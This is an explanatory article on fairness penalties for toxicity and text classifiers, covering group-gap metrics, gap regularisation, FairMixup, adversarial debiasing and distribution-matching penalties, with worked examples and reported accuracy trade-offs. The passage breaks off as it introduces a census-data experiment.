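# Gap regularisation and FairMixup in text classifiers: what narrowing group gaps costs in accuracy

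## Group gaps in text classifiers and how they are measured

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories, such as toxic or harmless, positive or negative, or different occupations. News sites and social networks use these programs to filter comments. A group gap is any measured difference in a classifier's scores, decisions or errors between two groups, such as comments that mention Muslims and comments that mention Christians. Gap regularisation and FairMixup are two ways of training a classifier to have a smaller gap. Both add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, and both can reduce accuracy.

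Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, trained toxicity classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the fault to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment.

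Training adjusts a model's internal weights until its scores match the human labels as closely as possible. If a word usually appears in comments labelled toxic, raising the score whenever the word appears improves the match, but it also raises the scores of harmless comments containing that word. This can happen even when the labels are correct. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page on the case, most of the training comments with identity words for race, religion and gender really were toxic. The data had too few harmless comments with those words for the model to distinguish the effect of the words from that of the surrounding text.

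In 2024 Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025, *Lost in Moderation*) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services, like those early models, relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. One of the five, Jigsaw's own Perspective API, will close on 31 December 2026 (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*). Platforms are moving to large language models instead.

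### The Civil Comments data

Much of the research on these gaps uses one dataset, known as Civil Comments or the Jigsaw data. The comments were posted between 2015 and 2017 on roughly 50 English-language news sites that used the Civil Comments plugin. When the plugin shut down, its operators released the comments, and Jigsaw hired crowd workers to label them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1.8 million comments with toxicity ratings, 450,000 of which also have identity labels.

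For toxicity, raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". A toxic comment is one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. About ten raters judged each comment, though some comments had more than a hundred, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). Each comment's label is the fraction of raters who found it toxic, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* gives 0.5 as the usual threshold at or above which a comment counts as toxic. The raters didn't see the comment that each one replied to, so they lacked some of the context a moderator would have.

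The identity labels came from questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", with a list of groups to choose from. Human readers can recognise a phrase like "same-sex marriage" as a reference to gay people where a list of words would miss it. The labels record whether a comment mentions a group. They hold no information about who wrote it, and the data set's TensorFlow page notes that the released files do not include user ids. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) treats these labels as a record of whether a comment discloses "aspects of personal identity", which sounds as if commenters were describing themselves, though raters were not asked about that.

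Other data sets do label the author, for example by sorting tweets according to whether the writer uses African American English. A filter that scores harmless comments about Black people too highly obstructs anyone's discussion of that topic, while a filter that scores African American English too highly removes posts by the people who use it, on any topic. Closing one of these gaps does not necessarily affect the other. Sometimes the right label also depends on the author. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested language models on posts containing slurs, and the human raters of those posts had to assume that the author belonged to the group in question before deciding whether the slur expressed pride or was an insult.

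Groups in Civil Comments also differ in their base rate, the share of a group's examples whose true label is positive (here, toxic). Borkan and colleagues count 8.0% of all comments as toxic, compared with 13.7% of those mentioning women and 28.4% of those mentioning gay or lesbian people. These figures may not hold for news comments in general, partly because Jigsaw used a model to select some of the comments that raters checked for identities.

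### Three gaps on forty invented comments

A toxicity classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold and flags every comment whose score reaches it. The table below shows how many of forty made-up comments, twenty that mention group A and twenty that mention group B, received each score.

| Comments | Score 0.9 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.3 | Score 0.1 | Average score |
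|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, toxic (4) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Group A, harmless (16) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Group B, toxic (2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Group B, harmless (18) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 0.20 |

The base rate is 20% for group A and 10% for group B.

The **demographic parity gap (ΔDP)** is the absolute difference between the two groups' average scores, with toxic and harmless comments taken together. The twenty comments about group A average 0.40 and the twenty about group B average 0.24, so ΔDP = |0.40 − 0.24| = 0.16. *Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021), which introduced FairMixup, defines the gap this way. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) instead compares the rates of positive decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags eight comments about group A and two about group B, so ΔDP = |0.40 − 0.10| = 0.30.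 Because the same classifier has a different ΔDP under each definition, figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

When base rates differ, even a perfect classifier has a nonzero ΔDP. It would score every toxic comment 1 and every harmless comment 0, so its average score would be 0.20 for group A and 0.10 for group B, a ΔDP of 0.10. Reducing that gap to zero would force the classifier to make some errors. Chuang and Mroueh note more generally that demographic parity can rule out the perfect predictor when group and label are correlated.

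The **equalized odds gap (ΔEO)** compares the groups separately among truly toxic and truly harmless comments, then adds the two differences. A perfect classifier has a ΔEO of zero whatever the base rates. Using average scores, ΔEO = |0.80 − 0.60| + |0.30 − 0.20| = 0.30. Using decisions at the 0.5 threshold, the filter catches all four toxic comments about group A and one of the two about group B, and it wrongly flags 25% of the harmless comments about A and 6% of those about B, so ΔEO = 0.50 + 0.19 = 0.69. Adragna and colleagues halve the sum, which would give 0.35.

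**Difference in equal opportunity (DEO)** is the difference between groups in the share of truly toxic comments that the classifier catches. In the table it is |4/4 − 1/2| = 0.50. Borkan and colleagues use a similar measure, the Equality Gap, which compares one group with the rest of the data. The terminology varies here as well. *Inducing Group Fairness in LLM-Based Decisions* (Atwood, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) measures "equality of opportunity" on wrongly flagged harmless comments. That is arguably the more natural choice for a comment filter, since the complaint about "I am a gay man" concerned a harmless sentence, and DEO as defined here counts only toxic ones.

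Any gap computed from decisions depends heavily on the threshold. If the operator raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, the filter catches two of the four toxic comments about group A and one of the two about group B, and it flags no harmless comments. DEO drops from 0.50 to zero, although no score has changed and toxic comments about group B are no more likely to be caught than before. Borkan and colleagues proposed measures that cover all thresholds at once for this reason.

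### Accuracy and the filter that never flags anything

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. At the 0.5 threshold, the invented filter flags five harmless comments and misses one toxic comment. It classifies the other 34 of the 40 comments correctly, so its accuracy is 85%.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative examples. The filter is right about five of the six toxic comments (83%) and 29 of the 34 harmless ones (85%), so its balanced accuracy is 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

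Average precision (AP) measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above the rest, so it doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the filter flags. AP is the average of the precision values as the threshold is lowered step by step, each weighted by the recall gained at that step. In the table, a threshold of 0.9 flags half of the toxic comments at a precision of 1. Lowering it to 0.7 adds another third and reduces precision to 1/2, and lowering it to 0.3 adds the last sixth and reduces precision to 6/21. So AP = 1/2 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 6/21 ≈ 0.71. Chuang and Mroueh plot AP against ΔDP and ΔEO to show the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

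A filter that gives every comment a score of 0, and so calls them all harmless, is right about all 34 harmless comments and wrong about all six toxic ones. Its accuracy is 85%, the same as the working filter's. ΔDP, ΔEO and DEO are all zero because it treats the two groups identically. The failure shows only in balanced accuracy, which is (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, and in AP, which falls to 0.15, the overall base rate. On the full Civil Comments collection, where 8% of comments are toxic, the same filter would be 92% accurate. A penalty that drives a classifier towards this state can therefore appear to remove the gap without harming performance if the paper reports plain accuracy as its only other measure.

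High balanced accuracy does not guarantee a small gap. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models as hate-speech classifiers on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other six groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. On harmless sentences, the gaps largely vanished once the wording was identical. The apparent differences in the wider test set came from reclaimed slurs, which it included only for some groups. Gaps measured on real comments need to be read with this in mind, because comments about two groups differ in much besides the group they mention, and the gap mixes the classifier's response to identity words with its response to the rest of the text.

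### Before, during and after training

A developer can act on a gap before, during or after training. Before training, the developer can change the data. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 presumably harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented identity words. The summed differences in false-positive rate across identity terms fell from 74.13 to 52.94, while the classifier's overall ranking quality barely changed (from 0.960 to 0.959, where 1 means that every toxic comment outranks every harmless one). After training, the developer can adjust the model's scores or decisions. In the invented table, lowering the threshold to 0.2 for group B alone would catch both toxic comments about that group and close the DEO, but it would also flag seven of the group's 18 harmless comments. This remedy requires knowing which group each new comment mentions. Gap regularisation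 and FairMixup act during training. The penalty uses group labels on the training examples, and the finished classifier can then run on text alone. Chuang and Mroueh, citing a textbook on fairness in machine learning, give the usual argument that optimising a fairness measure during training can preserve the most usefulness. This argument is about what is possible, so experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy a given penalty preserves.

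## The gap penalty and the trade it sets

Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a number that grows as a comment's score moves away from its label. Gap regularisation adds the group gap to that quantity. In the form that Chuang and Mroueh give, training minimises

average loss + λ × ΔDP.

The ΔEO version minimises

average loss + λ × ΔEO.

The penalty weight λ sets how much extra average loss training will accept for a smaller gap. With λ = 2, a change that reduces the gap by 0.01 lowers the training objective if it adds less than 0.02 to the average loss. With λ = 0, there is no penalty. Developers usually train at several values of λ and plot the results. Because λ weighs the gap against loss rather than accuracy, the same value can turn many correct decisions into errors on one dataset and almost none on another.

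The penalty uses average scores rather than decisions because training needs a gradient, the slope that shows which way to move each model weight. A decision changes only at the threshold, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves a gap in decisions unchanged. In *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) define both gaps on decisions but substitute average scores where they need a slope. The absolute value has no slope at exactly zero, but they point out that exact zeros rarely occur. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) still uses both penalties as comparison methods, computed on scores in each batch.

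### One training step

Chuang and Mroueh trained their toxicity classifier in batches of 200 comments, with equal numbers from each group. For each batch, the program averages the classifier's scores separately for each group. Suppose the averages are 0.40 for group A and 0.24 for group B, a gap of 0.16. Each score counts for a hundredth of its group's average, so the slope of the penalty is +λ/100 for every score in group A and −λ/100 for every score in group B. The program adds these slopes to those of the ordinary loss, calculates the resulting slope for each of the model's weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the combined loss. This tends to lower group A's scores and raise group B's.

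This push lowers the scores of toxic and harmless comments about group A with equal force, and the force is the same whether the gap is 0.16 or 0.01. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is −log(s) for a toxic comment with score s. When averaged over 200 comments, it pushes that score up with a force of 1/(200s), which balances the penalty's push at s = 1/(2λ). If λ is below 0.5, the loss pushes harder than the penalty at every score. At λ = 2, toxic comments about group A would settle at 0.25 if each score could move independently and the gap stayed open, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would miss them. Real scores can't move independently, because the model scores every comment with the same weights, but the calculation shows how a large λ can turn correct decisions into errors.

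Each batch gives an estimate of the gap. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages of 100 comments has a standard error of √(0.3²/100 + 0.3²/100) ≈ 0.04. A true gap of 0.16 is four times that size, so the estimate has the correct sign in nearly every batch. With a true gap of 0.02, about a third of batches would show the wrong group ahead, and the penalty would push scores in the wrong direction. Taking the absolute value also adds a bias. Two groups with identical true averages would show a gap of about 0.03 in a typical batch. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that its own unfairness penalty has the same kind of bias when estimated from a sample.

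Fairness penalties are more reliable when computed on larger batches. In a test in *fairret* (2023), which presents a library of such penalties, the average penalty over batches came close to its full-data value once each batch held about 1,024 examples, but was mostly meaningless for very small batches. Unlike Chuang and Mroueh's batches, these did not hold equal numbers from each group. *FairNVT* (2026) also warns that its batch-level fairness loss becomes less reliable when batches are small and one group is much rarer.

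For the ΔEO penalty, Chuang and Mroueh drew equal numbers from each combination of group and label, so a batch of 200 has 50 comments per combination. With the same spread of scores, each of the two differences that make up ΔEO then has a standard error of 0.06. This sampling also changes the ordinary loss, because half of every batch is toxic, while the toxic share of the full data is much smaller. This rebalancing may cause part of any difference between a ΔEO-penalised classifier and an unpenalised one.

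A small gap in training may not carry over to new examples. Chuang and Mroueh proposed FairMixup for this reason. FairMixup blends examples from the two groups in gradually changing proportions, which makes a path from one group to the other, and it penalises the total change in the classifier's average score along that path. On census data, they found that gap regularisation gave a better trade-off than FairMixup on the training examples, but not on the test examples.

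### What the penalty removes from a classifier

Chuang and Mroueh's Proposition 2 gives an exact solution for a simplified case in which each comment is represented by an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, and the classifier's score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The label direction, d, is the average embedding of toxic comments minus that of harmless ones. The group direction, g, is the average embedding of one group's comments minus that of the other's. For a classifier with weights v, v·d is the difference between the average scores of toxic and harmless comments, called the label separation. Similarly, v·g is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and its absolute value is ΔDP.

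To get a formula, the proposition uses a simple loss that rewards label separation, squares the gap, and adds a term that keeps the weights small. Training then minimises

−v·d + (λ/2)(v·g)² + (λ₂/2)|v|²,

where λ₂ sets the strength of the last term. Setting the slope to zero gives

v = (1/λ₂) × [d − g × (g·d)/(|g|² + λ₂/λ)].

Without the penalty, the weights point along the label direction. The penalty subtracts part of the label direction's component along the group direction, and subtracts more as λ grows. In the limit, the weights are at right angles to the group direction, and the two groups have the same average score.

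In a two-dimensional example, the first number in a comment's embedding reflects which group the comment mentions, and the second reflects how many insults it contains. The label direction is (1, 1), so toxic comments are higher on both, and the group direction is (1, 0). With λ₂ = 1, the formula gives weights of (1/(1+λ), 1).

| λ | Weights | Gap | Label separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
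| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.1 |

As λ grows, the classifier stops using the first number but keeps its full weight on insults, so it loses only the separation that the first number provided. Squaring the gap makes the penalty fade as the gap shrinks, so the gap never quite reaches zero. The real objective uses the plain absolute gap. In this example, that would give weights of (1−λ, 1) up to λ = 1 and (0, 1) from then on, closing the gap completely at λ = 1.

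In general, with λ₂ = 1, the penalty reduces label separation by λ(g·d)²/(1 + λ|g|²). This reduction is zero only if g and d are at right angles, in which case the unpenalised classifier had no gap to close. Accuracy need not fall when separation does. If insults alone distinguish every toxic comment from every harmless one, the classifier with weights (0, 1) makes no errors despite the lost separation. Accuracy on new comments can even rise if the training data exaggerated the link between the group and toxicity, as in the Wikipedia data, where "gay" appeared mostly in abuse.

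Real classifiers use a different loss from this model and usually have several layers, so the formula doesn't predict their accuracy. But it explains why results vary so much between datasets. How much accuracy drops depends on how much of the evidence for the label is also evidence of the group, and on whether the remaining evidence is enough to predict the label.

### The floor set by base rates

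Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how much error a developer must accept to close ΔDP when base rates differ. Write p for a group's base rate, m for its average score, and E for its mean absolute error, the average distance between score and label when toxic counts as 1 and harmless as 0. The derivation takes two steps:

1. Within a group, the average score can't be further from the base rate than the average comment's score is from its label, so |p − m| ≤ E.
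2. The distance from one base rate to the other is at most the length of the route through the two average scores: |p_A − p_B| ≤ |p_A − m_A| + |m_A − m_B| + |m_B − p_B|.

The middle term is ΔDP. Replacing the outer terms with the errors gives

E_A + E_B + ΔDP ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

If scores are all 0 or 1, E is the group's error rate. In Chuang and Mroueh's toxicity data, 18.8% of comments mentioning Black people and 6.4% of those mentioning Asian people are toxic, a difference of 12.4 percentage points. With ΔDP at zero, the two error rates must add up to at least 12.4 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 6.2% or more. If the developer accepts a ΔDP of 0.05, the sum can fall to 7.4 points. A developer who starts with a perfect filter can close the gap only by missing toxic comments about Black people or flagging harmless comments about Asian people.

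Zhao and Gordon note that overall accuracy can understate these errors, because the bound counts both groups equally whatever their size. If one group supplied a fifth of the comments and had all 12.4 points of error, overall accuracy would fall by only 2.5 points.

The floor applies to total error, not to the increase in error, so a weak classifier may already be above it. The invented filter in the previous section has mean absolute errors of 0.28 and 0.22 for its two groups, a total of 0.50, while their base rates differ by only 0.10, so the floor does not require the filter to get worse. Zhao and Gordon's own experiment was similar. They predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with base rates of 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They reduced the gap by adversarial debiasing, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the classifier's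 internal representation and the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail.

| Strength of debiasing | ΔDP | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

The summed error was already above the floor of 0.197 before any debiasing, so the floor did not cause the later rise in error. Reducing ΔDP from 0.189 to 0.032 added 0.9 percentage points to the overall error rate. The strongest setting added another 3.5 points but reduced ΔDP by only 0.004 more.

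The two-number example shows why closing the first part of a gap can reduce label separation only slightly. Part of the fall in separation comes from the weights shrinking, which doesn't change any ranking. Dividing by the length of the weights removes this effect and leaves separations of 1.41, 1.34 and 1.09 at λ = 0, 1 and 9, with gaps of 0.71, 0.45 and 0.10. Raising λ from 0 to 1 closes 37% of the original gap and reduces separation by 5%, while raising it from 1 to 9 closes another 49% and reduces separation by another 17%. The first reduction is small because the unpenalised weights already point in the best direction for separating the labels (if comments scatter equally in all directions), and near that direction a small turn has little effect on separation.

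*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated data, though it adjusted scores after training. Closing 35% of the gap reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 74.6%. Aiming for exact parity closed 83% of the gap on held-out data and reduced accuracy to 70.2%.

ΔEO has no floor of this kind, because a perfect classifier already has a ΔEO of zero. Real classifiers are imperfect, so reducing ΔEO can still lower their accuracy. Suppose the wording of a comment is ambiguous and comments about group A are more often toxic. A classifier that takes the group into account will be right more often, but it will also give higher scores to harmless comments about A, which raises ΔEO. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) shows that when the other features carry no information about the group once the label is known, a classifier with zero ΔEO can do no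 better than one that ignores the group. The paper also proves that along the best attainable frontier, each further reduction in this gap loses at least as much usefulness as the one before. The proof measures both the gap and usefulness in units of information, and it allows the developer to choose at random between two classifiers.

### What a zero score gap can hide

Chuang and Mroueh give an example of a classifier that incurs no ΔDP penalty but is still unfair. It gives a score of 1 to 60% of one group and 0 to the rest, and it gives 0.6 to everyone in the second group. Both groups average 0.6, so ΔDP on scores is zero. The classifier flags 60% of the first group at a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.7, but it flags all of the second group at 0.5 and none of it at 0.7.

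A few extreme scores can have the same effect. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe one group with scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 and another in which everyone gets 0.5. The averages are equal, but at a threshold of 0.45 only one of the five people in the first group passes, while everyone in the second does. They found a milder version in practice when a network trained with the ΔDP penalty on census employment data gave men and women nearly the same average score but score distributions with visibly different shapes. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) notes more generally that reducing a penalty on average scores does not guarantee a smaller gap in decisions.

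One response is to measure the gap at many thresholds. The **threshold-averaged gap** is the mean, over those thresholds, of the absolute difference in the share of each group that the classifier flags. Chuang and Mroueh use the nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. In the 60/40 example, the difference is 0.4 at the first six thresholds and 0.6 at the last three, so the average is (6 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6)/9 ≈ 0.47, which they report as 0.5.

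A group's average score equals the share of the group that reaches a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The gap in average scores is therefore the difference between the groups' shares, averaged over thresholds, so differences in opposite directions cancel. In the example, the classifier flags more of the second group at low thresholds and more of the first at high ones, and these differences cancel exactly. The threshold-averaged gap takes the absolute value of the difference at each threshold before averaging, so nothing cancels. Han and colleagues prove that the score gap can never exceed the threshold-averaged gap. They propose replacing ΔDP with the area between the groups' cumulative score curves, which equals the threshold-averaged gap. When they re-evaluated existing methods with their measures, they concluded that earlier work had underestimated the tension between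 fairness and accuracy.

### Penalties that compare whole distributions

The other reply changes the penalty itself, so that training matches the groups' full distributions of scores. The most common choice is **maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)**. It relies on a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two scores from 0 to 1. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−(s − s′)²/l²), where the length l determines how close two scores must be to count as similar. The penalty is

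average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

If the distributions match, the three averages are equal and the penalty is zero. In the 60/40 example with l = 0.1, scores of 0, 0.6 and 1 are too far apart to count as similar. Average similarity is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 within the first group, 1 within the second and almost 0 between them. The penalty is therefore 1.52, close to its maximum of 2, even though the classifier's ΔDP is zero.

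Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, tested an MMD penalty at Google under the name MinDiff. They applied it only to examples whose true label was negative, to equalise false-positive rates, and compared it with an earlier penalty on the correlation between score and group. With two groups, that correlation is the difference between the average scores, rescaled by the spread of the scores and the sizes of the groups, so the earlier penalty is closely related to the gap penalty. On the census income data, the correlation penalty reduced the gap in false-positive rates from 0.14 to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. MMD brought the gap below 0.01 with accuracy above 83%. The two penalties performed about equally at small λ and differed only as λ grew.

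Prost and colleagues also tried both penalties on a production classifier that flags undesirable items. The false-positive rate for the protected group was 5.22 times that of the majority with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, and neither penalty harmed the main task. But MMD has an extra setting, l, and accuracy dropped when they made it much smaller than 0.1, because the penalty then reacts to very slight differences between the distributions.

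Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a penalty built from the same three averages. It adds the logarithms of the two within-group similarities and subtracts twice the logarithm of the between-group similarity. They prove that for two bell-shaped distributions this quantity never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of difference. Because λ can rescale either quantity, the smaller one is not necessarily the better penalty, and the case for the method depends mainly on its experiments. These used census records, court records and photographs of faces, with ten runs per method. The table gives their results for gender on the census income data, in percentage points with standard deviations.

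| Training | Accuracy | ΔDP | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
| ΔDP penalty | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.31 ± 0.47 | 2.42 ± 0.85 | 2.27 ± 1.04 |

Liu and colleagues label the last column ΔEO, but they compare only people who truly have high incomes, so it is DEO as defined here. The ΔDP penalty reduced ΔDP by 92% but more than doubled DEO, an increase far larger than either standard deviation. DEO is one of the two differences in ΔEO, and the penalty may have reduced the other.

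This can happen because the groups have different base rates. Suppose a classifier catches a share T of positive examples and wrongly flags a share F of negative ones, with the same T and F in each group. Its ΔDP on decisions is then the difference in base rates multiplied by (T − F). With base rates of 31.0% and 11.3%, T = 0.7 and F = 0.1, ΔDP is 0.12. Pushing it towards zero means giving the groups different values of T or F, or making the classifier so poor that T and F are equal. Penalties that match whole distributions have the same conflict if they ignore the labels. In the same experiment, an MMD penalty on the network's internal representations also more than doubled DEO.

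The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty also ignores the labels, but both of its gaps in the table are small. By the same arithmetic, a useful classifier with nearly equal T and nearly equal overall rates must have unequal false-positive rates, which DEO leaves out. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's advantage also depends on measuring decisions rather than scores. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report that the average scores of high-earning men and women differ by 15.25 ± 2.58 points with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty and 11.25 ± 2.75 with the ΔDP penalty.

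In these results, a ΔDP penalty usually reduced DEO as well, by between 39% and 95% in eight of ten combinations of dataset and group. DEO rose in the other two, both involving gender and income. In one of these, on a newer census dataset, it rose from 2.13 ± 3.64 to 5.37 ± 0.32, an increase smaller than the standard deviation of the unpenalised runs. The loss of accuracy also varied widely. On the newer census data with race as the group, the penalty cut ΔDP from 10.06 to 0.56 points with no loss of accuracy. On photographs that human raters had labelled attractive or not, with gender as the group, it cut ΔDP from 51.66 to 0.46 points, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 62.4%.

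## The first toxicity test: comments mentioning Black or Asian people

Chuang and Mroueh compared gap regularisation with FairMixup on 22,835 comments from the Civil Comments data that mention Black or Asian people. They chose this pair because its base rates, 18.8% and 6.4%, were the furthest apart, which makes it a hard case for ΔDP. Closing the gap would conflict less with accuracy if the two groups had similar base rates, so the results may not hold for other pairs. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath make a related complaint that tests of methods like FairMixup rely on datasets with a single, relatively large minority group.

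BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turned each comment into an embedding of 768 numbers. Training adjusted only the three-layer network that converts this embedding into a toxicity score. FairMixup blended the embeddings of comments from the two groups because the words of two comments can't be averaged directly.

Freezing BERT limits what any penalty can do. The small network can ignore part of an embedding, but it can't recover a distinction that the embedding lacks, such as the difference between an insult and a quotation of one. Training BERT's weights as well might let the classifier learn such distinctions and lose less accuracy as the gap narrows. But with far more weights to train, the classifier could also overfit the training comments more easily. This experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

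For each method, Chuang and Mroueh trained the network at several values of λ, in batches of 200 comments. They repeated the training on ten random splits of the data, each with 4,570 comments (about a fifth) held out for testing, and averaged the results. Besides the two penalties, they tried unpenalised training and adversarial debiasing.

### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing, the method in Zhao and Gordon's census experiment, trains the classifier to make it harder for a second network, the adversary, to predict the group. Their adversary used the classifier's internal representation, while the one tested on the comments uses only the classifier's score. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) introduced the score-only version in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. To reduce ΔEO instead of ΔDP, they also give the adversary the true label. The score then helps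 the adversary only if it contains information about the group that the label does not already reveal.

Write g for the slope of the classifier's ordinary loss and h for the slope of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's weights. Ordinary training moves the weights against g. Adversarial debiasing moves them against

g − (the part of g that lies along h) − αh.

The middle term removes any movement that would help the adversary, and the last term makes the adversary's predictions worse. The number α plays much the same role as λ.

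Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with artificial data in which a useful input, u, averages one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0. An ordinary classifier based its predictions on 0.7u + 0.7r, where r is the group number, so it favoured group 1 through both inputs. After debiasing, the formula was 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels group 1's higher average on u, so the two groups have the same distribution of scores. Deleting r from the inputs would have left the difference in u. In the toxicity experiment, the classifier is not given a group number and would have to learn an equivalent correction from the embedding.

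In theory, this method is stricter than a penalty on average scores. If the best possible adversary can't predict the group, the groups' entire score distributions must match. But the proof assumes that both networks converge during training, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to guarantee.

### How to read the trade-off curves

Each value of λ produces one point, made up of a classifier's average precision (AP) and its gap on the test comments. Joining the points gives a curve for each method. Unpenalised training has no λ, so it gives a single point. One method has a better trade-off than another if it has higher AP at the same gap, or a smaller gap at the same AP.

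Comparing gap regularisation and FairMixup at the same λ would be misleading, because the same λ can penalise the classifier more under FairMixup. The FairMixup penalty is always at least as large as ΔDP, since the total change in average score along a path can't be smaller than the difference between its two ends.

For comparison with the curves, a perfect classifier would have an AP of 1 and a ΔDP of 0.124 on these comments. A classifier that gave every comment the same score would have a ΔDP of 0 and an AP between 0.064 and 0.188.

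Chuang and Mroueh found that FairMixup had a consistently better trade-off than gap regularisation and adversarial debiasing, for both ΔDP and ΔEO. They published the toxicity results only as curves, without a table of values, so the results show which method did better but don't include a figure for the AP lost in closing, say, half of the gap. *You Only Debias Once* (2025), which also trained a small network on BERT embeddings of Jigsaw comments, presents its trade-offs as curves too.

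The curves also don't show the threshold at which a moderator would use the classifier. The forty invented comments from the first section show why the threshold matters. Suppose training lowers every score in group A by 0.2, except scores of 0.1, which fall to zero. Group A's average then drops from 0.40 to 0.24, the same as group B's.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ΔDP on average scores | 0.16 | 0 |
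| Average precision | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Group A comments flagged at 0.5 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Group B comments flagged at 0.5 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

A site that flags comments at 0.5 would make exactly the same decisions with this classifier as before, and would still flag comments about group A four times as often as comments about group B. A trade-off curve, however, would show the gap completely closed and a lower AP. AP fell because some toxic comments about group A now rank lower relative to comments about group B, which matters only at other thresholds. For the census data, Chuang and Mroueh also measured the gap across nine thresholds, which would detect this problem, but for the comments they reported only the gap in scores.

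### Scores along the path between the groups

To compare the trained classifiers, Chuang and Mroueh plotted the average score along the path that FairMixup uses. The path runs from the embeddings of comments about one group to those of comments about the other. Each point in between is a set of blends that combine embeddings from the two groups in a fixed proportion. They subtracted each curve's starting value, so every curve begins at zero and the absolute value of its endpoint is ΔDP.

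For all the comparison methods, the average score rose over the first part of the path and then fell. FairMixup produced a nearly straight line with a shallow slope, and it had the smallest ΔDP. The gap penalty has no direct effect on the rise and fall, because ΔDP depends only on the average scores at the two ends of the path. If the average score rises by 0.10 and then falls by 0.07, the gap penalty uses the difference of 0.03, while the FairMixup penalty uses the total change of 0.17.

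These plots are weaker evidence for FairMixup than they may appear, because FairMixup trains the classifier to have a flat path, so a flat path mainly confirms that the training worked. The blended embeddings do not belong to real comments, so a hump in their scores affects nobody directly. A hump would matter if classifiers that have one were also less predictable on new comments. The reasoning behind FairMixup is that a classifier with a smooth path has fewer ways to achieve a small gap on the training data by accident, so its gap should change less on new data.

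### Training and test gaps on census data

Gap regularisation minimises the measured gap directly, so it should do better than FairMixup on the training examples. If some of that success is accidental, it should lose that advantage on new examples. Chuang and Mroueh tested both predictions on the census income data, which cover more than 40,000 people, with men and women as the groups. The classifier was a two-layer network with 200 hidden units, trained ten times in batches of 1,000.

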